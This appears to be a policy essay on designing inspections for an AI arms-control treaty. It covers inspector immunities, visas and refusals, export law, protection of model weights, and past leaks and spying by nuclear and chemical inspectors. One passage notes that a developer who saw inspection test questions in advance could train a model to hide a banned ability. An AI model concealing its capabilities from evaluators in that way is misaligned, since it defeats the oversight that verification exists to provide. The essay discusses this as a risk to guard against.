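It would be better to give inspectors paper notebooks, or devices with too little memory to hold a frontier model, than to define papers so that they exclude weights. A guard could check the type of device without reading anything on it. The definition would help a court decide a case later, but a guard at the door would have to read a drive to find out whether it contained weights, and would read the inspector's notes in the process. The IAEA agreement offers a legal basis for rules on inspectors' devices and notebooks, because it allows the agency and a state to agree "appropriate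 security precautions" for papers and codes. The OPCW and INF rules have no equivalent clause for papers.

**Samples** of weights would be even more dangerous. Under the OPCW rules, staff of the inspected site normally take the sample while inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion. Analysis takes place on site where possible. Otherwise, at least two designated laboratories must analyse the sample, and the OPCW's secretariat must return whatever they do not use.

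Sending samples to outside laboratories is sensible for chemicals, because a few grams can show that a factory made a banned substance without giving anyone a stockpile, although the analysis may reveal a trade secret. A sample of weights large enough to test would be the entire model, and sending it to two laboratories would create two more places to steal it from. An AI treaty could use the word "sample" only for items such as file fingerprints and the results of agreed tests, and prohibit inspectors from taking weights off site. Inspectors could still leave with a list of everything they were taking, signed by both sides, as OPCW inspectors do.

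**Equipment** rules carry over better because they already let the inspected state check what inspectors bring. The OPCW requires each device to match the description on an approved list and carry the organisation's authentication. Under the stricter INF standard, escorts examined each item to make sure it could not "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements", and anything that failed stayed locked up at the airport until the team left. An ordinary laptop would fail that test because it can run any program. Applied literally to AI, the INF rule would limit inspectors to purpose-built devices or to computers at the site. This would protect the weights, but inspectors would need a way to check that the site's computers were not giving false results.

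**Coded communication** protects inspectors from eavesdropping, but an encrypted link can also carry a stolen file without the inspected state knowing. One solution is to limit the speed of the link, which would not require the state to read any messages. At 10 kilobits per second, a 3,000-word report takes less than half a minute to send, while a one-terabyte model would take about 25 years. The limit would not stop an inspector from describing a valuable training method, which might fit on one page, and it works only if the inspector has no faster connection.

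The INF arrangement would protect secrets less well than it appears to. Inspectors could call their embassy only on telephones that the inspected side provided, but their duty of secrecy let them disclose what they learned if their own government permitted it. The United States could therefore authorise its inspectors to pass on Soviet information, and vice versa. This made sense when the aim was for each government to learn about the other's missiles, but in an AI treaty the owner of a secret would also need a say in whether it is disclosed.

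Inviolable living quarters would mean that the police could not search an inspector's hotel room for a drive holding copied weights. The protection is still worth having, particularly for inspectors who stay for months, but it increases the need to keep any copy from leaving the inspected site. The same is true of protection in transit, because a country through which an inspector travels cannot know what is in inviolable papers and probably has little reason to investigate.

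Transit rules raise another difficulty, because AI companies often run their models in data centres abroad. A treaty between the United States and China would not bind a third country where an American company kept its servers. The same problem arose under the INF Treaty with American missiles in Europe. Britain agreed to admit Soviet inspectors through a separate exchange of notes, reproduced in the British foreign ministry's treaty series (FCDO, 1991). An AI treaty would need similar agreements, or many more members.

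An inspectorate could also keep lawfully obtained copies of model weights for too long. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would let officials test models at the agency's own facilities. If the agency had the same privileges as the IAEA, all documents "belonging to it or held by it" would be inviolable wherever they were, and national courts could not seize them. A developer that believed the agency still had a copy it should have deleted could not get a court order to search for it. So the agency's own rules would have to require deletion and let someone independent check.

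OPCW rules give observers the same immunities as inspectors, except for the protection of samples and equipment. In a challenge inspection, the observer represents the country that made the accusation. An AI treaty that copied this rule might let an official from a rival government enter a frontier laboratory with papers that the host state could not search or seize. States could keep observers out of rooms where the weights are accessible, or not allow observers at all.

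### Does broad immunity shield wrongdoing?

The objection to diplomatic-type immunity is that it protects people who deserve punishment. In 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher, and Britain allowed the people in the building to leave the country. When the government later proposed diplomatic immunities for arms inspectors, Lord Cledwyn reminded the House of Lords of its long-standing concern about abuse by embassies. The government argued that few inspectors would come and that visits under the Stockholm agreement would last two or three days (Hansard, January 1988).

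The short length of visits was a fair answer for inspectors watching military exercises, because it left less time for assaults, smuggling and unpaid rent. It offers much less protection against the theft of weights, which may take only minutes. A rule to prevent the repetition of an abuse, like the one in the OPCW annex, is also of little use once a model has leaked.

The argument against narrow immunity is that it invites harassment. A hostile state can claim to have found drugs in an inspector's luggage, or charge them with causing a car accident, and functional immunity does not cover private offences, whether real or invented. Even when an act is plainly official, local courts may take years to accept this, as they did with Cumaraswamy. An inspector who expects such treatment might be more lenient with the inspected state.

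However, the Cumaraswamy case is weaker evidence for diplomatic-type immunity than it looks. Functional immunity already covered his official work, but Malaysia did not respect that immunity. Diplomatic status might not have helped him either, because under the Vienna Convention, diplomats who are citizens of the country where they serve are normally immune there only for official acts.

The threat of a false criminal charge is a better argument for full immunity from prosecution, but protection from arrest removes most of that threat. An inspector whom the police cannot detain can leave the country, where the charge will do much less harm. Full immunity matters more to resident inspectors, who may live beside a site for years and cannot do their job from abroad. For short visits, full protection from arrest combined with functional immunity would protect an honest inspector from most harassment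 while still allowing prosecution for private crimes. States that chose this combination would do well to omit the IAEA's condition that protection from arrest applies only so far as the work requires, because the police would be the first to decide what the work requires.

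## How can a state refuse inspectors or limit what they see?

Immunity does little for an inspector who cannot enter the country. Nuclear and chemical treaties let states reject individual inspectors and escort the ones they admit, and American law also lets the United States refuse an inspection altogether. Export controls could also keep foreign inspectors away from AI models, even if nobody meant to obstruct them. Iran has gone further than any of these rules allow by keeping the IAEA out, since June 2025, of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed.

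### Rejecting inspectors by name

The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it wants to send. The rules for Iran, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), are typical. The Director General sends the government the inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and Iran has thirty days to reply. It doesn't have to give a reason for refusing, and it can withdraw its consent later. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The model agreement that FAS has put online contains the same rule, and neither text specifies how many refusals would impede inspections.

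Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. Under the version for EU countries, the IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), an inspector counts as accepted unless the agency receives a rejection within three months, so a government can no longer block an inspector by not answering. Iran signed an Additional Protocol but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

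Under the chemical convention's Verification Annex, the OPCW sends each member a list of its inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks. A state that doesn't object within 30 days is again treated as having accepted them. It may later object to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team. Otherwise, a government could delay the inspection by objecting to team members one by one.

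An AI inspectorate would have a harder time finding acceptable inspectors. Many people who can examine a frontier model have worked for one of the few companies that build them, and a competitor could fairly object to letting them in. The United States and China might also reject all of each other's citizens. The inspectorate could still recruit from other countries, but it would have fewer experts to choose from.

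### Visas and notice

A state can also delay inspectors by processing their visas slowly, and a long notice period gives it time to hide evidence. The newer rules limit both visa delays and notice periods.

| Rule | Iran's safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol (EU version) | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within a month, valid for at least a year | Within 30 days, valid for at least two years |
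| Notice | 24 hours or a week, depending on the site; some routine visits unannounced | 24 hours; two hours or less for another building at a site inspectors are already visiting | For a challenge inspection, at least 12 hours before the team arrives |

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex allows OPCW inspectors to enter a state many times on one visa. Repeat entry matters more than the 30-day limit, because a team that had to apply before every visit could not arrive at 12 hours' notice. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* would require states to issue visas within 48 hours of an application, but that treaty is not in force.

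The challenge inspection rules on the FAS website provide for 12 hours' notice, but the state may take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it inside the site. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. This is a reasonable compromise for a chemical plant, because nerve agent leaves traces and heavy equipment is hard to move unseen, but it would give the owner of a banned AI model ample time to delete it.

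### What American law allows

Title III of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets the rules for OPCW visits to American sites. The Act covers only chemical inspections, so an AI treaty would need its own statute. Congress would probably face the same constitutional questions and might well answer them the same way.

**Warrants.** The US government must first ask the site's owner for consent. If the owner refuses, which they may do "for any reason or no reason", the government needs a warrant. For a routine visit, a judge must issue one promptly if the government shows that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, and therefore probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. An owner who defies the warrant risks a fine of up to $25,000 a day and a year in prison.

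This mostly fits the convention, which lets a state consider its constitutional rules on searches when giving access during a challenge inspection. If those rules limit access, the state must try to resolve the concern in some other way. A judge who found no probable cause could still leave the OPCW without an answer. The risk would be greater with AI, because the evidence might consist of a rival's intelligence reports. The Act requires the government to give the judge "appropriate evidence or reasons" from the accusing state, and an accusing state that had intercepted a laboratory's messages might prefer to drop the accusation rather than reveal how it got them.

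The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would also require access within 24 hours, which leaves little time for a refusal, a warrant application and a hearing. Congress could instead make consent to inspections a condition of a licence to train large models. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. AI has no such history of regulation, so a company would have a decent chance of overturning the condition in court.

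**Escorts.** An FBI agent must accompany every OPCW team, while staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. Congress evidently wanted someone to watch the inspectors but did not want the visit to become a search for other offences. The convention provides for escorts, and India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, says an enforcement officer must accompany inspectors to observe their work and clear up ambiguities. Escorts would be at least as useful in an AI laboratory, provided they understood what was on the screen. An FBI agent without training in machine learning might not notice an inspector running a program that copied weights.

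**Objections to inspectors.** The President may object to an inspector as a risk to the country's national security or "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision. The convention allows this because it doesn't require a state to give reasons, but the President would have to object before the OPCW announced the inspection. Almost any capable AI researcher from a competing country could pose a risk to American economic interests, so a similar clause in an AI statute would let the President exclude many of the best candidates.

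**Samples.** No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. This fits poorly with the convention, under which the OPCW's Director-General is supposed to choose which designated laboratories do the analysis. The Director-General could partly avoid the conflict by choosing American laboratories, which have held that designation. The convention also permits reservations to its annexes if they are compatible with its purpose, and the Senate attached the same rule when it approved ratification in 1997. But if every member had such a rule, each state's samples would stay in laboratories on its own territory, where its government could pressure the staff.

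The rule makes more sense for model weights, because it would keep copies from leaving the country. It would also rule out the proposal in the MIRI drafts to test American models at an agency's own facilities abroad.

**National security.** Section 307 of the 1998 Act lets the President refuse any inspection he or she decides could endanger American security. The convention has no such exception. It allows a state to cover equipment, switch off computer screens and restrict access to particular rooms, but the state must let the inspection take place. Using the Section 307 power would therefore put the United States in breach, because a state cannot normally rely on its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty. The section opens with the words "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", which a President could treat as a reason not to use the power.

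A state can lawfully limit inspections by openly negotiating a security exception. Britain's agreement with the IAEA, published by the UK government (2018), lets it remove facilities from the list open to inspection at any time for national security reasons, if it gives the agency advance notice. The IAEA could accept such a broad exception because Britain is allowed to have nuclear weapons and volunteered its civil sites for inspection. The United States and China would probably seek something similar for AI models that their armed forces use. If they got it, each could move a banned project to a military data centre, and the treaty would do little to stop the projects that worry the other side most.

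### When showing a model counts as exporting it

An inspection can break export law even if nothing leaves the country. Under the American Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States generally counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Showing the person the code or explaining it aloud can be enough. A Chinese inspector who read a company's training code in San Francisco could therefore put the company in breach if exporting that code to China required a licence.

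In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export control for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Developers are still subject to other export rules, which can require a licence when an exporter knows that an item will help a foreign military intelligence service, even if the item otherwise needs no licence. A company would be unwise to admit a foreign inspector without written permission from the government.

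American law already has a good model for that permission. A licence exception called GOV, in section 740.11 of the regulations, covers items that the IAEA uses for official safeguards work. Its more detailed terms for the OPCW cover controlled technology that foreign inspectors see at a site or hear about from the staff, but exclude samples collected in the United States. A version for AI could let inspectors read code and view test results while still requiring a licence to export the weights. The existing exception would not help an AI inspectorate, because it applies only to named organisations.

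On 16 October 2026, China proposed stricter controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Sending a Chinese model's weights to a laboratory abroad would probably require a licence, unless the developer had already published them, but a foreign inspector who only sent prompts to the model probably wouldn't need one.

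Inspections inside China are harder to predict. The country's 2020 Export Control Law also applies when Chinese people or companies provide controlled items to foreigners, which could include letting a foreign inspector read code in a Beijing office. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. If that requirement applied to inspections, a company could refuse access while its registration was pending, and the government could deny obstructing the inspectors.

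### How Iran has obstructed inspectors

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how a government can first use the rules and then ignore them. In October 2019, guards stopped an inspector at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran said this happened after an alarm detected traces of explosives. Diplomats told reporters that Iran had briefly held her and taken her travel documents. Iran then cancelled her accreditation. The IAEA disputed Iran's account and called her treatment unacceptable.

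Iran could lawfully cancel the inspector's accreditation because it could withdraw consent at any time, but holding her was probably unlawful. Article 10 of the safeguards agreement gives inspectors in Iran the protections of the IAEA's 1959 immunities agreement, which bars their arrest. Iran could have argued that the bar applies only as far as the work requires, and that inspecting a uranium plant does not require explosives. The IAEA could have asked for binding arbitration, but it protested instead, and its Board held a special meeting. By then the inspector had left the country, so winning a case would have changed little for her.

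In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several more inspectors at once. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said they were about a third of the core group of inspectors with the most experience in Iran. He accepted that the safeguards agreement formally allowed this but objected to how Iran had used its right. The agency could propose replacements, and its Board could treat the withdrawals as repeated refusals that impeded inspections. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse them. But Iran could point to the inspectors it still accepted, and the agreement does not distinguish between inspectors by experience.

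The most serious obstruction was Iran's, which began with the war of June 2025. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States later joined in. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the remaining inspectors left. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

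Inspectors regained some access that autumn. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September. According to Grossi, Iran then allowed visits to almost all the undamaged facilities (quoted in Ahmadova, 2025, *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material*). Iran renounced the Cairo agreement in November, after the Board passed a resolution demanding more information.

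A second round of attacks began on 28 February 2026. In June the Board again demanded access, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war later that month, and Grossi expected inspections to follow, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Iran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final agreement.

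Iran's bombed nuclear sites were still closed to inspectors in November. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Before the 2025 war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but the agency has not been able to verify it since the June 2025 bombing, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

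Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. A government that expects more air strikes has an obvious reason to hide what survived the last ones. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and it has accused inspectors of spying, a charge that the next section examines.

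But the safeguards agreement already provides for emergencies. If unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, Iran and the agency must promptly agree on another way for inspectors to do their job. The Cairo agreement looked like such an arrangement. Nothing in the safeguards agreement lets Iran suspend inspections on its own, and it stays in force as long as Iran belongs to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was Iran's legal obligation, and he appears to be right.

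The IAEA has few ways to enforce inspectors' access in Iran. Its Board can demand urgent action, and has done so. The Board can also find that the agency is unable to rule out diversion of nuclear material to weapons, report this to the Security Council, and cut off technical assistance or suspend Iran's rights as a member. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can block them. This veto would be a greater weakness for an AI treaty, because the two most important countries to inspect would be the United States and China, which are both permanent members.

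### Rules for an AI agreement

An AI treaty should limit vetoes over inspectors without abolishing them. A government must be able to reject someone it believes to be an intelligence officer, and it can't always reveal why. The treaty could let it reject any name on the list as long as it keeps a minimum number of accepted inspectors, for example thirty, with a set share of experienced specialists. If the number of accepted inspectors fell below the minimum, the government's latest refusals would lapse. Under this rule, Iran could not have removed so much of the core team in a single day without accepting equally experienced replacements. The treaty should also copy the OPCW's rules that an inspector is accepted unless the state objects and that no state may change a team after the inspectorate has announced a visit.

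When a state accepts an inspector, it should issue a multiple-entry visa valid for two years or more, which would remove the delay before each visit. For replacement inspectors, the test-ban treaty's 48-hour limit is a better model than the OPCW's 30 days.

Each member would have to write an export-control exemption into its own law before the first inspection. The exemption should cover what inspectors of any nationality see, hear and measure on site, but not copies of the weights. Countries that host data centres would also need to adopt it, and countries whose technology a laboratory uses might need to as well, since American export rules can apply to American technology abroad.

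Disputes need a deadline measured in hours. Under the IAEA's arbitration rules, each side has thirty days to name an arbitrator, the two arbitrators have another thirty to choose a chair, and the tribunal then has no deadline for its ruling. An AI treaty could have a standing panel that must rule on a refusal within, say, 72 hours. Meanwhile, the site would have to disconnect the disputed storage from its network and give inspectors fingerprints of the files, which would expose any later change. Fingerprints reveal almost nothing about a model, so this is easier to accept than immediate entry. However, a dishonest owner could still leave out the fingerprint of a file they wanted to hide.

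The treaty must also set a penalty for a state that ignores the panel. The most credible penalty is probably to release the other members from their own limits on training, since this does not require a Security Council vote. But a government that wanted to resume training could then make a false accusation, hoping that its rival would refuse entry. Only a finding by the panel should therefore release the other members, and only after the accused state has had a short final period to open the site.

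## Have international inspectors leaked secrets or spied?

Yes, but few cases are proven. American officials admitted in 1999 that their government had gathered intelligence in Iraq through UN weapons inspectors. In 2020 the OPCW found that two of its former inspectors had mishandled secret material about a suspected chemical attack in Syria. Iran accuses the IAEA of helping Israel to kill Iranian scientists but has not published evidence that outsiders can check.

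Secrets can leave an inspectorate in four ways. An inspector may work for a state, a state may penetrate the agency, someone may give material to the press, and inspectors take home whatever they remember. Model weights could leak in any of these ways except through memory.

### Inspectors who work for a state

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them, according to the plan for the body that replaced it (United Nations, 2000).

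UNSCOM came to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons, and that the units hiding them also guarded Saddam Hussein. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners that inspectors could carry. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use the following year. Inspectors recorded coded Iraqi messages, and couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. US and UN officials gave this account to the Washington Post, whose January 1999 article Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*

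In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA). American officials decided what was relevant, passed it on to UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest.

The Clinton administration confirmed and defended the interception. It argued that UNSCOM had asked for the equipment and that UN resolutions called on states to help with intelligence. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same units to hide weapons and protect its leader, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

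Accounts differ on how the United States used the extra material. Newspapers reported that it helped American planners choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. An American spokesman quoted by CBS News denied that anyone had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi government. People close to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said he had convincing evidence that someone had, according to a Post report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. Vest and Madsen (1999) allege that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies, but that claim lacks the official confirmation that makes the case against the United States strong.

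UNSCOM had a good reason to eavesdrop on the people hiding the weapons, but it made the mistake of depending on governments to decode the messages. Once the NSA controlled the recordings, UNSCOM could not tell whether it was receiving everything relevant. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material.

An AI inspectorate could end up in the same position. Computer logs that show whether a company ran a banned training job also show how it trains its lawful models. If the inspectorate had too few experts to read the logs, it might ask an American or Chinese agency for help. The 2025 MIRI draft's rule on unfiltered reporting would give both governments such material automatically.

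In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that inspectors' relations with intelligence agencies be "one-way only", the Acronym Institute reports, so agencies could send inspectors tips but would get nothing in return. This rule would suit AI inspections well, provided the inspectorate had its own analysts and computers. It would not stop an inspector from secretly copying a model for a government.

### Agencies that a state has penetrated

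On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post reported a separate American operation. Three years earlier, technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its office in Baghdad. According to the Post's unnamed American sources, the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders.

According to Springer in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the alleged antenna operation would be worse than the radio interception because UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly, and Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation. The allegation therefore still rests on a detailed press report, whereas the radio interception has been admitted.

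If the report is right, honest inspectors spent years working beside a listening device. Whoever builds a machine that inspectors bring to a data centre could likewise add hidden storage or a transmitter. As a precaution, the inspectorate could buy several identical machines and let the inspected state choose one to take apart. The state should also choose which machine the inspectors use, because taking one apart would not reveal a device hidden in only one of the others.

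The IAEA has lost secrets to a government it inspects. In May 2025, it reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Press reports had said in 2022 that IAEA papers were among the Iranian nuclear files Israeli agents stole from Tehran in 2018, and that Iranian officials had used the IAEA papers to prepare cover stories. It is not publicly known how Iran got the papers. They might have come from an employee, a hacker or a diplomat from a member state. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian officers trying to hack the network of another inspectorate, the OPCW.

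Iran accuses the IAEA of leaking information to Israel. Its officials have long said that the agency exposed the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents supporting this. That summer a member of Iran's parliament claimed that spy chips had been found in inspectors' shoes. Iran has not released enough for outsiders to authenticate the documents or examine the chips.

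Israel also had other sources. The stolen files described Iran's weapons research in detail, and the Security Council had published some scientists' names in its sanctions lists. It listed Fereydoun Abbasi, for example, in 2007, and he survived a bombing in 2010. The public evidence falls well short of establishing what Iran alleges, but it does not prove that the IAEA is innocent. A denial from its Director General would not prove that either, because the head of an agency might not know what a government is doing inside it.

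An AI inspectorate would hold information worth stealing even if it never stored weights. A developer that saw the test questions in advance could train a model to hide a banned ability. A developer that obtained plans for upcoming visits could hide violations before inspectors arrived. Reports on how testers got a model to help with a weapon could serve as instructions for doing it again. If the agency did store weights, one break-in could expose the models of several companies, which is a strong argument against storing them centrally.

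### Disclosure to the press

The best-documented leak from an inspectorate concerns Douma, a town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later a website published an internal engineering assessment that two gas cylinders found in the town had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which suggested that rebels had staged the attack.

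The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two suspects Inspectors A and B. They are Ian Henderson, who wrote the assessment, and Brendan Whelan, who helped draft the mission's interim report.

According to the investigators, Henderson asked university professors for help after his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public information, but it also held documents and images in the OPCW's most secret category. He exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it.

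Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing secret details of the investigation with its staff. The report called both men's breaches deliberate and serious. However, it found too little evidence that either had given the assessment to the website, so the inquiry did not identify the leaker. It also noted that both men had refused to cooperate.

The inspectors describe a dispute over science. In *Statement by Ian Henderson*, Henderson (2020) told a UN meeting that managers had kept the inspectors who went to Douma out of the later analysis. He said the final report reversed the team's view without explaining what had changed. He also rejected the label "whistleblower".

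Whelan (2026) says he tried to raise his concerns internally. In March 2019 he wrote to the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, to complain that the final report left out the advice of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. He asked for a meeting but did not get one. Arias eventually replied by reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement, and an aide later told staff that Arias's instructions were to "not engage with this person".

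Whelan challenged his punishment at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour and awarded him €20,000. Though highly critical of both men, Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) points out that the judges faulted the disciplinary procedure and did not rule on what happened in Douma. It adds that Whelan showed internal material to an invited panel in Brussels in October 2019, a month before WikiLeaks began publishing OPCW documents.

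Later evidence supports the OPCW's conclusion about the attack. In 2023 a separate OPCW team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter and found no evidence that anyone had staged the scene, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

But the OPCW could be right about Douma and still have treated its critics badly. Maté (2026), who supports the two inspectors, reports in *‘Highly Protected’* that the allegations against Whelan included putting secret information in his letters to Arias, the OPCW's head. If so, the OPCW treated a complaint to its own head as a breach of secrecy, which is hard to defend.

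Such disputes would probably be more common at an AI inspectorate, because experts disagree about what test results show. An inspector might believe that managers, to please a powerful government, had hidden evidence of a model's dangerous ability. The inspectorate could let team members attach a dissent to the secret version of a report, and give an independent reviewer the clearance to read it. Inspectors would then have less reason to go to the press, though some still would.

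People with authorised access have already leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked an early Mistral model. Mistral had marked the customer's copy so that it could be recognised. Marking copies helps to trace leaks and may deter them.

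### Knowledge carried in the head

Nobody can memorise a frontier model's weights, since reading out a trillion of them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. But an expert could easily remember how the network is arranged, what data the company used, how it rewarded the model for good answers or which expensive experiments failed, and guards cannot search for any of this at the exit. Knowing about the failed experiments would save a competitor the money of repeating them.

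Knowledge of how inspectors work is valuable too. Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who left Iraq in 1994, claimed that Iraqis who had worked at the IAEA taught people in the country's secret weapons programme how inspections worked and what inspectors could miss. The claim is plausible, because Iraq hid a large programme from the agency until 1991, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. But Hamza later exaggerated Iraq's nuclear work, so his word alone is weak evidence. Iraq could also have learned a lot by watching inspectors.

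Employees usually have a better opportunity to steal secrets than inspectors do. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to the uranium enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which built its enrichment programme on them. Khan had years to study the technology, while a visiting inspector may have a few days.

The best protection is to show inspectors only what they need to answer their question. Someone who counts chips or compares file fingerprints doesn't need to see training code. Inspectors who must read the code will remember what they learn, but that information should lose value fairly quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas a good centrifuge design stays useful for decades. A leak would still be a risk in the first few months, when a competitor would benefit most.

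### How common are leaks?

Nobody knows how often international inspectors have leaked secrets or spied. The known cases are few compared with the amount of inspection, since the IAEA alone carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. But they don't include spying that was never detected, and they came to light largely by luck, when officials talked to reporters about UNSCOM and when Israel stole the Iranian files.

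Any estimate of the total number of leaks depends on what share become public. Five known cases would imply about ten in total if half become public, and 250 if one in fifty does. There is no good evidence for choosing between these figures.

Even an accurate rate of leaking and spying by past inspectors might be too low for AI inspectors, because few past inspectors had access to anything so valuable and so easy to copy. Suppose one inspector in a thousand would steal a model if given the chance. If 200 inspectors had that chance, and their decisions were independent, the probability of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Careful hiring can reduce the risk, but giving far fewer people that chance would be safer.

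### Hiring and keeping inspectors

The UN responded to the UNSCOM affair by changing who employed the inspectors. In its report to the UN Security Council, the panel that reviewed Iraqi disarmament in 1999 recommended limiting the use of experts whom governments supplied free of charge. It also wanted staff from a wide range of countries and a "clear United Nations identity".

In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC); France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. Most of UNMOVIC's staff were to be UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. The chairman could accept experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances.

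This was a sensible reform, and an AI inspectorate should copy it, because an inspector whose salary and next promotion come from a government has a reason to please that government. But inspectors can hide their loyalties whoever employs them. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who became a UN under-secretary-general, spied for the CIA in the 1970s while bound by Article 100.

**Pay** would make the reform harder to copy for AI inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Some engineers would accept the lower pay because they believe in the work, but others would soon leave for AI companies. Borrowing engineers from governments or AI companies would fill the posts cheaply but bring back UNSCOM's problem of divided loyalty.

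Paying a small group of specialists close to market rates would be better. Fifty people at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is modest for a treaty between major powers. Member states might object to paying inspectors several times what they pay their own ministers. Higher salaries would also do little to deter an inspector from stealing for a government that could offer far more.

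**Vetting** has a similar limit. National security services have the best records for checking a candidate's background, but a government that wanted to place a spy would approve its own candidate. Vetting by one state can also distort an inspectorate's work. When the United States took over the interception in Iraq, it denied the results to Ritter, the inspector who had proposed the operation, partly because of his marriage to a Russian. The inspectorate should therefore make the final decision on each candidate itself, and check inspectors' finances regularly after hiring them.

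Background checks would probably not have prevented the Douma breaches. Henderson and Whelan had both risen to team leader at the OPCW, left, and come back at a lower rank. After the breaches, the OPCW added confidentiality training and required staff to confirm their obligations every year. These measures should reduce careless mistakes, but the OPCW had called these breaches deliberate.

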